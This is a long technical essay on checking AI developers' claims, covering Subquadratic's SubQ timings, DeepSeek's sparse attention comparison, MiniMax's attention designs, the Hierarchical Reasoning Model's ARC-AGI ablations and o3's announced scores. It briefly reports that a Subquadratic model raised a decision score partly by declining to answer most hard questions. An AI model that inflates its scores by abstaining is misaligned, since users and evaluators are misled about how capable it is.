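Converting an existing model is common and sensible because training a large one from scratch is very expensive, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. SubQ scored 85.4% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and much of the knowledge behind that score probably came from the donor model. The report compares SubQ with models from OpenAI and Anthropic but gives no scores for the donor, so readers cannot tell whether the conversion made the model better or worse. It is also unclear how much the architecture contributed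 to the long-text results. The company found that extra training on long texts was the most consistent way to improve retrieval, and acknowledged that it had not run the same training on models with other architectures.

Will Depue, an independent researcher formerly of OpenAI, told journalists in June that Subquadratic "may have built something real and useful". But Depue did not think the public evidence justified the stronger claim that the company had solved quadratic attention. This still seems the right reading of the June evidence. The timings showed a fast layer and the benchmarks showed a good model, but outsiders could not examine the selection method that was supposed to make both possible.

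### Timing the public model

On 2 December 2026 Subquadratic opened its API to the public with a new model, SubQ Savant, which accepts up to 4 million tokens. Alex Whedon, a co-founder and by then the chief executive, said the company had held off on offering 12 million tokens so that customers could first get used to 4 million (Dotson, 2026, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model*). Businesses it had worked with typically used only 100,000 to 200,000.

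Outsiders can now check prices and speeds. In June they could not verify the company's claim that a long-text test cost $8 on SubQ, compared with about $2,600 on Anthropic's top model. Subquadratic's *SubQ Savant* page now lists $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens.

Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a median wait of 10.28 seconds for the first token of an answer when the input is 1 million tokens long, and 45.00 seconds when it is 4 million. The model processes the whole input during this wait, so the wait should reflect how attention's computation grows with input length. Making the input four times as long increased the wait by a factor of about 4.4. Linear growth would give a factor of 4, and quadratic growth would give 16.

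A ratio of 4.4 is still consistent with a small quadratic part. If the wait is bn + cn² seconds, with n in millions of tokens, then b + c = 10.28 and 4b + 16c = 45.00, which gives b ≈ 9.96 and c ≈ 0.32. The quadratic part would take 0.3 seconds at 1 million tokens, 5 seconds at 4 million, and 47 seconds at 12 million, where it would be more than a quarter of the total. Ordinary variation between requests could equally explain the difference between 4 and 4.4.

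A fixed delay at the start of each request would distort the ratio the other way. If that delay were about 8 seconds, quadratic growth would fit both of the company's figures. A user could test this by timing a very short prompt, or one of 2 million tokens. The 2-million-token prompt would take about 17 seconds with quadratic growth and the delay, or about 21 seconds with nearly linear growth.

Repeating the company's two measurements once costs 50 cents. Adding the 2-million-token prompt and running twenty rounds costs $14. Caching, which means storing earlier work for reuse, can distort the timings. Savant charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input, so the service clearly does this. If a tester times a 1-million-token text and then extends it to 4 million, the server may need to process only the new part. Starting each prompt with a different random string should prevent this,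 because a server can normally reuse stored work only for the opening stretch that two prompts share.

Batching also introduces error, because servers usually process several customers' requests together and the wait depends on how busy the servers are. A tester can reduce this error by alternating short and long inputs at different times of day and comparing medians.

Repeating the test would not reveal what hardware Subquadratic used. A company can split a long input across many processors, as Ramirez and colleagues describe doing during training. If Subquadratic gave a 4-million-token request 3.7 times as many processors as a 1-million-token request, and the work divided perfectly, quadratic growth would also produce a ratio of 4.4. The flat price per token is some evidence against quadratic growth, because the longer request would then cost sixteen times as much to serve but bring in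 only four times as much money. However, a startup can use investors' money to sell below cost for a while.

The service could also discard part of the input before the model reads it. Users can test for that by scattering facts through a text and asking questions whose answers depend on several of them. They can also rerun RULER, a public set of 13 retrieval tasks on which the company reports a score of 92.6% at 4 million tokens. With 100 questions per task, the input would cost about $520.

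A careful user could therefore confirm that Savant is fast, cheap and accurate on very long inputs, which is most of what a customer needs to know. But the user could not confirm from the same results that SSA needs 575 times fewer operations per attention layer at 4 million tokens, as the company says, or even that the model's attention is linear. A model could also stay well below a ratio of 16 if it used dense attention in only a few layers, or if it chose tokens with a quadratic method that takes very little compute.

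Subquadratic reported its own scores at launch, but outside testers have begun to examine its other products. Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026) ranked a smaller Subquadratic model narrowly first among models built for making decisions. It also found that one of the model's gains came from declining to answer. On a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the model attempted 22%, down from 50% for its predecessor, and its accuracy fell from 9% to 2%. A company would be unlikely to include that detail in its own announcement. But the model accepts at most 384,000 tokens, so the test has little bearing on attention over millions of tokens.

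### Zyphra's published method

In October 2026, researchers at Zyphra, another AI company, published a method with a similar aim and explained how it works. The method, described in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer* (Lufkin, Dawes and colleagues, 2026), arranges the keys of earlier tokens in a tree. It divides the keys into chunks and computes a few summary keys for each chunk, then groups the summaries into larger chunks and summarises those, and so on. To find the tokens relevant to a query, it starts at the top of the tree and opens the smallest set of chunks whose estimated weights add up to a chosen share of the total, such as 75%. It repeats this at each level until it reaches individual tokens, then runs ordinary attention on only those tokens.

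Suppose the chunks hold 16 items each and there are four levels of summaries. Each chunk at the top covers 16⁴ = 65,536 tokens, so a text of 1 million tokens has 16 of them. A query that opened two chunks at every level would examine 16 items at the top and 32 at each of the four steps below. That is 144 items in all, instead of up to a million. Real queries open more chunks, and the number grows with the length of the text.

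The method depends on whether a summary can reveal that a chunk contains something relevant. Dense attention would give a chunk a total weight, before scaling, whose logarithm is

F(q) = log Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

with the sum running over the chunk's keys. Computing this exactly would mean examining every key. Lufkin and colleagues instead work it out in advance for a few learned reference queries and draw the tangent to F at each one. For a new query, they use the highest of these tangents as the estimate. Because F is convex (it curves upwards), a tangent never lies above it. A summary can therefore underrate a chunk but never overrate it, and the main danger is that the search passes over a chunk it should have opened.

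They also measured how many tokens a model must attend to in order to cover a given share of the attention. In six long works of fiction, that number grew with the length of the text, but more slowly than the length. The total compute their method needs therefore grows faster than linearly but slower than quadratically. Subquadratic says that Savant's compute per token stays the same at any length. If Savant attends to a fixed number of tokens and the pattern in fiction holds more widely, it should cover a shrinking share of the attention as texts get longer. The loss would probably appear first in tasks that depend on the whole text, such as finding its most frequent words. Ramirez and colleagues report that most of SubQ's remaining errors on RULER were already in tasks of that kind.

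Lufkin and colleagues converted models with up to 35 billion parameters and found little or no loss on mathematics, coding and retrieval, except that models without a built-in signal for word order got worse at retrieval. Their evidence on speed is weaker than Subquadratic's, because their advantage at long lengths comes from a theoretical model of the hardware, which predicts that the tree will become faster than a competing sparse method at about 500,000 tokens. Their suggestion that it could handle billions of tokens is an extrapolation.

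Their evidence on cause is much easier to check. Anyone can download Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the models they converted. The conversion added 81,920 parameters, took about a billion tokens of training and left all the original weights unchanged. Someone who repeats it can run the model with and without the tree and attribute any difference in quality to the new attention. *Hierarchical Sparse Attention Done Right* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had already presented a related method in July, with code. Subquadratic could enable a weaker version of this comparison, without revealing how SSA works, by naming the donor model and publishing its scores on the same tests.

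## DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp: a release designed as a comparison

On 29 September 2025, seven months before SubQ's launch, the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek published the kind of comparison that Subquadratic left out. It released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which it called experimental and had made by replacing dense attention with sparse attention in its existing model, V3.1-Terminus, while keeping the rest of the architecture unchanged. DeepSeek named the old model, published both models' scores and let anyone download both sets of weights, so outsiders could check whether the change had made the model worse.

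### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention works

DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) adds a small component called a lightning indexer to each attention layer. For every new token, the indexer scores all earlier tokens for relevance. The layer then runs ordinary attention on only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* (2025), gives the score of an earlier token s for a new token t as

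I(t,s) = Σⱼ w(t,j) · max(0, q(t,j)·k(s))

The indexer computes several small queries q(t,j) for the new token, a weight w(t,j) for each query, and one key k(s) for each earlier token. It counts a negative match between a query and a key as zero. The indexer takes much less compute than full attention, partly because it can use low-precision 8-bit numbers.

DeepSeek first trained the indexer to predict how much attention each earlier token received under dense attention, keeping the rest of the model frozen. After this short warm-up of 2.1 billion tokens, it turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens so that the model could adapt to attending to fewer tokens.

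The computation for attention over the selected tokens now grows linearly with the length of the text, because each token attends to at most 2,048 others. But for each token, the indexer still scores every earlier token, so its computation grows quadratically, as DeepSeek acknowledged. In a text of 128,000 tokens, the last token attends to less than 2% of the text. In a text of up to 2,048 tokens, the layer selects every token, so the result is the same as with dense attention.

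### One change at a time

DeepSeek tried to change only the attention mechanism. It drew the additional training text from the same mix it had used to prepare Terminus for long inputs. It also reported using the same data and algorithm in post-training, the later stage when a model learns to reason, use tools and follow instructions.

| Test | V3.1-Terminus | V3.2-Exp | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
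| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.1 | 83.6 | −2.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 21.7 | 19.8 | −1.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 76.1 | 74.5 | −1.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 80.7 | 79.9 | −0.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 74.9 | 74.1 | −0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 68.4 | 67.8 | −0.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0 |
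| SWE-bench Multilingual (software bugs) | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 96.8 | 97.1 | +0.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 88.4 | 89.3 | +0.9 |
| Terminal-bench (command-line tasks) | 36.7 | 37.7 | +1.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 38.5 | 40.1 | +1.6 |
| BrowseComp-zh (web research in Chinese) | 45.0 | 47.9 | +2.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2046 | 2121 | +75 |

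The new model scored higher than Terminus on seven tests, lower on six and the same on one. The losses are small: HMMT has 30 problems, so 2.5 points is less than one problem. DeepSeek attributed the losses on HMMT, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam to shorter reasoning. It reported that the gap closed in intermediate versions that generated about as many tokens as Terminus, but gave no scores for those versions. If sparse attention caused the shorter reasoning, it would still be responsible for the lower scores.

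Small differences are also weaker evidence than they seem. On SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems, the 95% interval for the change runs from about −6 to +5 points if the two results are independent. The interval is probably somewhat narrower because both models attempted the same problems. Even so, this test could easily miss a real loss of 3 points.

The experiment also had a design flaw. DeepSeek started V3.2-Exp from a Terminus base model and trained it on almost a trillion more tokens, but did not report results for a dense-attention model with the same extra training. If that training improved the model by a point or two, it could have hidden a loss of the same size from sparse attention. DeepSeek also wrote that it had merged several stages of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) into one, unlike in "previous DeepSeek models", but it is unclear whether these included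 Terminus.

DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing* explained that V3.2-Exp still needed larger-scale testing in real use, beyond the benchmarks, to find problems in rare cases. DeepSeek therefore kept Terminus on its API until 15 October, and users could switch between the models by changing one web address in their code. The company had just cut its prices by more than half and charged the same for both models, so price was no reason to prefer the new one. Users could send feedback through a link.

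This was a modest test, since it lasted about two weeks and users knew which model they were using. But DeepSeek had also published Terminus's weights under a permissive licence, so anyone with enough hardware can still repeat the comparison.

### What outsiders found

In its December report on the finished model, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek used outside results to argue that sparse attention had done no harm. On 10 November, V3.2-Exp and Terminus had closely matched ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. V3.2-Exp scored four points higher than Terminus in reasoning mode on AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents by Artificial Analysis. It also did better on several measures in Fiction.liveBench, which asks questions about long stories. DeepSeek noted that the long-context tests used questions the models had not seen before.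 The report cited none of the feedback that users had sent in.

The Arena result is weak evidence about DSA because many conversations there are short, and below 2,048 tokens the two kinds of attention do the same thing. AA-LCR is a much better test, because its inputs run to about 100,000 tokens and each token can attend to only about 2% of them. It has only 100 questions, so a four-point lead does not establish that sparse attention improved the model, but the test would probably have revealed a severe loss. DeepSeek chose which results to cite, but it could not prevent others from publishing worse ones, whereas a company testing in private usually can.

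On 17 November DeepSeek announced that its published demonstration code had arranged some numbers wrongly inside the indexer, which might have made the model perform worse. Anyone who had relied on that code in the previous seven weeks might have blamed sparse attention for poor results caused by the programming mistake.

The best independent check of quality came from Zhipu AI, a rival Chinese developer, which adopted DSA for its own model and described the results in *GLM-5* (2026). Zhipu adapted the model to sparse attention with 20 billion tokens, about a fiftieth of what DeepSeek had used, so extra training is less likely to have hidden a loss of quality. On inputs of 128,000 tokens, the sparse version matched or beat the dense one at finding planted statements, and its score on SQuAD, a reading test, rose from 79.7 to 86.0. On HotpotQA, where a question usually requires combining facts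 from two articles, the score fell from 66.3 to 63.0.

Zhipu also tried DSA on a smaller model. When it trained only the indexer and froze the rest of the model, the score at 128,000 tokens on RULER, the set of retrieval tasks that Subquadratic also used, fell from 79.21 to 71.35. After Zhipu trained the whole model on 150 billion tokens, the gap shrank to 0.35 points. The company called DSA "lossless by construction", but its own experiment contradicts this. A layer loses information whenever the indexer skips a token that matters, and the model has to learn to compensate.

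Other researchers used the weights to measure speed. Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-layer Indexer*, timed the parts of a DSA layer in DeepSeek-V3.2. At 128,000 tokens, the longest input the model accepted, the indexer's scan took two thirds of the time spent on attention, although DeepSeek had described this quadratic step as requiring little computation. *LiteTopK* (2026) reports that the time for attention over the selected tokens hardly changes with the length of the text.

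Dilbaz and colleagues also found that neighbouring layers select many of the same tokens, which nobody could have discovered through an API. Two neighbours share about 59% of their selections, or about 0.42 when measured as the tokens both chose divided by those either chose. A layer can therefore start work with the previous layer's selection while its own indexer is still running. This made the model write about 25% faster at 128,000 tokens without retraining, with what the researchers describe as a small loss of quality.

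DeepSeek itself kept DSA in later models. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers compress groups of tokens into single entries and apply DSA to those entries, while others compress more heavily and use dense attention. The company estimates that the larger V4 model needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token at a context length of 1 million tokens. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it trained sparse attention from the start, without a dense warm-up, and reduced the scan by restricting some indexers to candidates chosen by an earlier indexer. Computation per token in this model rises by only a quarter as the context grows from 4,000 to 1 million tokens.

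These later models changed too many things at once to serve as further tests of DSA. DeepSeek's continued use of DSA is some evidence that the company considers whatever quality was lost acceptable, if any was. But a company would also keep a slightly worse method if it saved enough money.

### MiniMax's reversal

A month after DeepSeek's release, another Chinese developer, MiniMax, moved in the opposite direction by using dense attention throughout its new model, M2. An earlier MiniMax model, MiniMax-Text-01, had mixed dense attention layers with linear ones, which keep a running memory of fixed size. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pre-training, explained the decision in MiniMax's *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025).

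According to Sun, the mixed design had looked as good as dense attention on the standard tests of the time, but at a larger scale it had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", in which one fact leads to the next. The team devised a substitute test for this weakness and improved the design until it seemed to match dense attention again. But they did not know whether the substitute would still predict real performance in a bigger model, or what other weaknesses they had missed. They also reversed course because the software for running linear and sparse attention was less mature.

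MiniMax's account gave no scores for the multi-hop weakness. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) later supplied figures, but from a different experiment, in which some layers attended only to a sliding window of recent tokens. That design scored about the same as dense attention on MMLU (85.6 against 85.5) and exactly the same on MATH (60.3) and on finding the most common words in a 32,000-token text (99.0). At 128,000 tokens, it scored 72.0 on the word-finding task, against 90.0 for dense attention. On one direction of a long-context translation test, it scored 45.0 against 60.0. After further training, it did worse than dense attention on one customer-service test (21.0 against 32.5) and better on another (67.5 against 62.3).

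Neither experiment is direct evidence against DSA, which, unlike a sliding window, can select a token from anywhere in the text. In Zhipu's tests, retraining a small model with alternating dense and sliding-window layers lowered its RULER score at 128,000 tokens by 30 points, while DSA lowered another small model's score by 0.35 points.

MiniMax's results do show that equal scores don't prove a new design has lost nothing, because a design with a serious weakness had passed the usual tests. Equal scores are informative only if the tests require whatever the new design removed. For DSA, that means tasks in which the relevant material exceeds 2,048 tokens, or in which a token starts to matter only once the model has understood another. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) proves that selecting a fixed number of tokens limits chained reasoning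 in certain hybrid designs. The proof does not cover DeepSeek's model, which has 61 attention layers and can make a new selection in each. Still, it suggests that Zhipu's 3.3-point drop on HotpotQA is more worth investigating than a drop of that size on most other tests.

### MiniMax tries again

In June 2026 MiniMax returned to sparse attention with a new model, M3. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu et al., 2026) describes a method that divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens and selects 16 of them, or 2,048 tokens in all. The team compared three models with 109 billion parameters: one used dense attention, one was sparse almost from the start, and one switched to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. Each trained on 3 trillion tokens in total, so extra training could not hide a drop in performance as it might have in DeepSeek's comparison.

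The model that used sparse attention from the start beat the dense one on most tests. The converted model was close overall but fell from 61.0 to 57.9 on HumanEval, a coding test, and from 76.2 to 73.7 on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. After more training on long texts, it scored 72.12 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, against 72.00 for dense attention. Within that score, it gained 2.24 points at finding planted statements but lost 1 point each at answering questions and tracking variables. On HELMET, another set of tasks, its score for ranking and using retrieved documents fell by 2.1 points. Lai and colleagues call the method "on par" with dense attention but list closing the remaining gap in long-context retrieval as future work.

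Their method also keeps a quadratic scan. At 1 million tokens, the method reduces attention computation per token by a factor of 28.4. Their formulas imply that the scan makes up about nine tenths of the remaining computation, and that the reduction cannot exceed a factor of about 32, however long the text. Measured speedups were smaller, at 14.2 times for reading the input and 7.6 times for writing the answer.

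One of their suggestions for closing the retrieval gap is to select more tokens when the model is answering. This would also be a good test of V3.2-Exp. Someone with the weights could raise the limit from 2,048 to 8,192 and rerun the long-text questions that the model got wrong but Terminus got right. If the errors disappeared, the selection was probably too narrow. If they remained, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model was trained to work with 2,048 tokens and may not be able to use the extra ones.

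## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: published code that separated the score from its explanation

DeepSeek and MiniMax compared their new designs with their old ones, while Sapient Intelligence, a research lab in Singapore, left most of that work to others but published the code they needed. In June 2025 it released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which solves puzzles rather than writing text. HRM has only 27 million parameters, and DeepSeek's language model R1 has about 25,000 times as many. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, credited its results to a design inspired by the brain. In a press release carried by ACN Newswire, Sapient's chief executive, Guan Wang, said that the model "actually thinks and reasons like a person".

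### How HRM solves a puzzle

The claim that attracted the most attention concerned ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. One unstated rule, such as "fill every closed shape with red", turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new grid and two attempts to transform it by the same rule, with every cell correct. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019 and the harder ARC-AGI-2 from 2025.

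HRM has two modules, each a small Transformer that keeps a set of numbers called a state. The fast module L updates its state several times, and then the slow module H updates its own once:

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x), repeated

z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L)

Here x is the encoded puzzle grid, and z_L and z_H are the two states. In the published experiments, L ran twice for each update of H, and the model ran this cycle twice, so one pass took six steps. The model then read its answer from z_H. According to Sapient, H makes abstract plans and L works out the details.

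An outer loop runs both modules for up to 16 passes. Each new pass starts from the states the previous one reached and can revise the answer. Training compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights after every pass. A learned halting signal determines when to move on to another puzzle.

Sapient also used data augmentation, making extra training examples by altering existing ones. It produced about 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating, flipping, shifting and recolouring the grids. At test time, HRM attempted 1,000 variants of each test grid, reversed the alterations in its answers and submitted the two most common.

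When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the test grid and an identifier for that puzzle and variant, without the example pairs. It has to learn during training which rule each identifier stands for, so Sapient trained it on the example pairs of the evaluation puzzles, though not on the answers to their test grids. This is legitimate, but HRM cannot attempt a new puzzle without more training.

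HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 5% on ARC-AGI-2, while OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5% and 3%. An ordinary Transformer of HRM's size scored 21% on ARC-AGI-1. Wang and colleagues attributed the difference to the combination of the hierarchy and adaptive halting, but did not measure how much each contributed. They also found that H's activity varied along about three times as many dimensions as L's, a ratio similar to one measured between regions of the mouse cortex. They acknowledged that this evidence was only correlational.

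### What ARC Prize found

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, keeps a "semi-private" set of puzzles off the internet to check such claims. It published its results in August 2025 in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks; the foundation gives the HRM paper's score on the 400 public tasks as 41%. The run took a little over nine hours and cost $148.50, including training. On 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, HRM scored 2% (two or three puzzles), which the foundation did not consider meaningful progress.

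A fall of nine points is less damaging than it looks, partly because the foundation had never matched the difficulty of the two ARC-AGI-1 sets. It would have expected a score of 10% or less if HRM had merely fitted the public puzzles. With only 100 hidden tasks, the 95% interval for the fall runs from about −1 to 19 points, so chance alone could explain it. HRM's score was impressive for a model of its size, and most of it held up on the hidden tasks. It was still far below the best results. A preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 76% to 88% on hidden tasks, according to *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025).

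ARC Prize then used Sapient's code to retrain the model with one part changed at a time and measured the effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| An ordinary Transformer of the same size in place of the two modules | At most about 5 points lower, and no difference with a single pass |
| More or fewer steps in H and L | Lower in both directions |
| One pass instead of two | 13 points lower |
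| One pass instead of eight | About half |
| Always 16 passes in training, without learned halting | A few points lower |
| Training on the evaluation puzzles' examples only | 31% instead of 41% |
| 300 variants of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost none |
| 30 variants instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

The hierarchy therefore contributed little. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) reports scores of 35.7% for the ordinary Transformer and 39.0% for HRM in *Less is More*. Even this small gap may overstate the hierarchy's benefit, because ARC Prize had not tuned the Transformer's settings and HRM used more computation for the same number of parameters.

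The outer loop mattered much more, raising the score from 19% to 39%. Most of its benefit came during training. When ARC Prize trained a model with up to 16 passes but allowed it only one at test time, the model still scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass. Learning to improve a half-finished answer apparently made the model better at its first attempt too.

Sapient had trained HRM on 960 tasks. When ARC Prize trained it without the 560 that were not part of the evaluation, the model kept about three quarters of its score. ARC Prize concluded that training on a puzzle's examples mostly stores a procedure for that puzzle in the weights, rather than teaching HRM general puzzle-solving skills that it then applies. The model could still apply what it learned from one evaluation puzzle to another. ARC Prize guessed that training on each puzzle alone would give a score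 of about 21%, but did not have time to check.

Sapient's researchers discussed the work with ARC Prize, but the comments ARC Prize published were about the identifiers, not the hierarchy. The researchers said showing the model a puzzle's examples had worked well on larger datasets, while identifiers worked much better on the small ARC set. ARC Prize did not test this. The criticism apparently did not change the minds of Sapient's founders, who still believed HRM could surpass Transformers entirely when Fortune (2025) profiled them that November.

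### Why the weights were not enough

ARC Prize's tests mostly confirmed the score but did not support Sapient's explanation for it. A tester with only the downloaded weights might have concluded that the outer loop was unimportant, because cutting the finished model from 16 passes to one at test time lowered the score by at most about 5 points. ARC Prize had to retrain the model to find that the loop had doubled the score.

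One programmer's test shows another way that weights can mislead. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *The Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, downloaded the version that Sapient had trained for ARC-AGI-2, set all the puzzle identifiers to zero and made only 10 variants of each puzzle. The model scored 0% on ARC-AGI-2 but 41% on ARC-AGI-1, almost exactly the published figure. The 41% is probably not a true replication, because without identifiers the model should have had no way to know which rule to apply. The most likely explanation is that ARC-AGI-2's training set reuses many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, including their answers, and the model had memorized some of them.

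Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) also retrained HRM in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, after removing the slow module and doubling the fast one from four layers to eight. The simpler model did as well as HRM or slightly better, and trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes on the same type of processor. They found that letting the model decide when to stop did not improve its answers at test time, and that running all the passes worked best.

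### A smaller model with an ablation table

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, complained that HRM's paper had no ablation table and relied too heavily on biology, which made it hard to tell which parts of the model helped. Jolicoeur-Martineau's simpler design, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), replaced HRM's two four-layer networks with one two-layer network. TRM had 7 million parameters and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that the TRM paper won first place in the competition's paper award.

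TRM still keeps two states, but Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets them more simply, as the current answer and working notes. On Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles on which HRM had scored 55.0%, TRM scored 87.4%. Its score fell to 82.4% with two separate networks, as in HRM, to 71.9% with a single state, and to 77.6% with seven states. So keeping two states had some value, even though using two networks did not help.

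The largest effect came from a part of HRM that had received much less publicity. To save memory, Sapient had adjusted the weights using only the last two of the six steps in each pass. It justified this with a theorem that applies if further steps no longer change the states. Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that Sapient's own plots showed the states still changing. TRM scored 56.5% when trained with Sapient's shortcut and 87.4% when trained through a full cycle of steps.

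HRM's paper lacked a table like this, although this one covers only Sudoku. Jolicoeur-Martineau does not know why repeating a small network works so much better than using a larger one, but suspects that large networks overfit when examples are scarce.

In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined a version of TRM whose weights ARC Prize had released. With a single attempt at each unaltered puzzle, the model scored 29.25%. Voting over 1,000 variants of each puzzle raised the score to 40.00%, so more than a quarter of that score came from test-time compute. When the researchers replaced each puzzle's identifier with a blank or random one, the score fell to zero. The model reached 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.50% after its last. They concluded that the trained model behaves more like a single-pass system than one that reasons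 in many steps, but acknowledged that recursion might have mattered during training.

### Guessing or refining

Researchers have since examined HRM's internals to find out what the repetition does. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, gave it Sudokus that were almost complete. HRM can solve extremely hard Sudokus, yet it sometimes failed when only one cell was empty. After reaching a correct answer on these easy puzzles, it kept that answer only about 75% of the time, which is further evidence against the assumption that its states settle. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed the problem and raised accuracy on hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

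Ren and Liu also followed individual hard puzzles from pass to pass. The error usually stayed flat for many passes and then dropped to zero almost at once, or the model got stuck on a wrong answer. They call this guessing, and tested the idea by giving the model more guesses. They altered the puzzles in several ways and combined several versions of the model saved during training. Together with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy to 96.9%.

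*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes the same process as gradual refinement. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the gradual improvement appears in averages over many puzzles. If each puzzle jumps from wrong to right at a different pass, the average rises smoothly.

Rodrigues and Kang also tested Sapient's account of the modules as planner and worker. To see how each module's state affected the answer, they overwrote one state at a time with the corresponding state from a different puzzle, or stopped it from updating. In Sudoku, H's state held the developing solution, and freezing L's had almost no effect. In mazes, the route was mainly in L's state while the model worked. Replacing that state from the fourth pass onwards reduced the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points, whereas replacing H's mattered only at the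 end. The modules do different things, but their roles change with the task. A recurrent Transformer with only one state also slightly outperformed HRM on Sudoku.

### Sapient's language model and the cost of retraining

Sapient came closest to a full answer in May 2026 with *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which applied a modified HRM to language and this time included ablations. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, an ordinary Transformer with 1 billion parameters scored 40.55%. Training it to predict only the answers, not the questions, raised this to 47.72%. Letting it read each question in both directions gave 53.15%, and switching to HRM gave 60.73%. All four models used about the same training computation.

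The most relevant test of the hierarchy compares HRM with a looped Transformer, which repeats one block of layers without separate fast and slow modules. With the same amount of computation, HRM scored 82.21% on the reading test DROP and the looped model scored 76.20%. This is evidence that the two modules can help in language, though it comes from the design's inventors and from a version with new methods for keeping training stable. It doesn't support the original explanation of the ARC-AGI score. Sapient has published the code, and the main model cost about $1,500 to train, so others can afford to check the result.

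Such experiments are much harder to run on the largest models. ARC Prize could afford many of them because a full run of HRM cost $148.50. Ricursive Intelligence's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* cites a 2023 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Retraining GPT-4 twenty times would therefore cost at least $2 billion, compared with about $3,000 for HRM. Developers of the largest models also rarely publish the training recipe.

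Retraining a smaller version is the obvious alternative, but which of two designs performs better can depend on their size. TRM beat HRM on puzzles while using about a quarter as many parameters. In Sapient's language experiments, a TRM with 1 billion parameters trained unstably and scored 67.63% on the mathematics test GSM8K, while HRM scored 84.53%. Sapient had halved TRM's repetitions to keep the computation equal, which may have caused these problems. When Sapient kept all the repetitions and used 0.6 billion parameters for both models, they scored almost the same on GSM8K, but TRM needed about twice as much computation.

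## o3 and Reflection 70B: announced scores and the models people received

ARC Prize could examine HRM's components because Sapient had published the model that produced the score. It could not do this with o3, a language model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI announced o3 with record scores on 20 December 2024, but the o3 it released in April 2025 did much worse on the same tests. Reflection 70B, whose weights a startup had published in September 2024, also fell short of its announced scores. Both developers said that the model people received was not the one that had produced the high scores.

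### The December scores

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI said that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems in FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. FrontierMath is a set of original advanced mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and one problem can take specialists hours or days. Each problem has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) states that a model gets one point for the right answer and nothing otherwise, and that Epoch keeps all but a few problems private.

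OpenAI also invited ARC Prize to test o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the grid puzzles that HRM later attempted. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% on 100 hidden puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. Each sample averaged about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. The two settings cost $26 and $4,560 per puzzle at prices OpenAI later charged for a related model. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

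An outside organisation had checked o3's ARC-AGI scores on hidden puzzles months before the public could use any version of the model, but nobody outside OpenAI had checked its FrontierMath score.

### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

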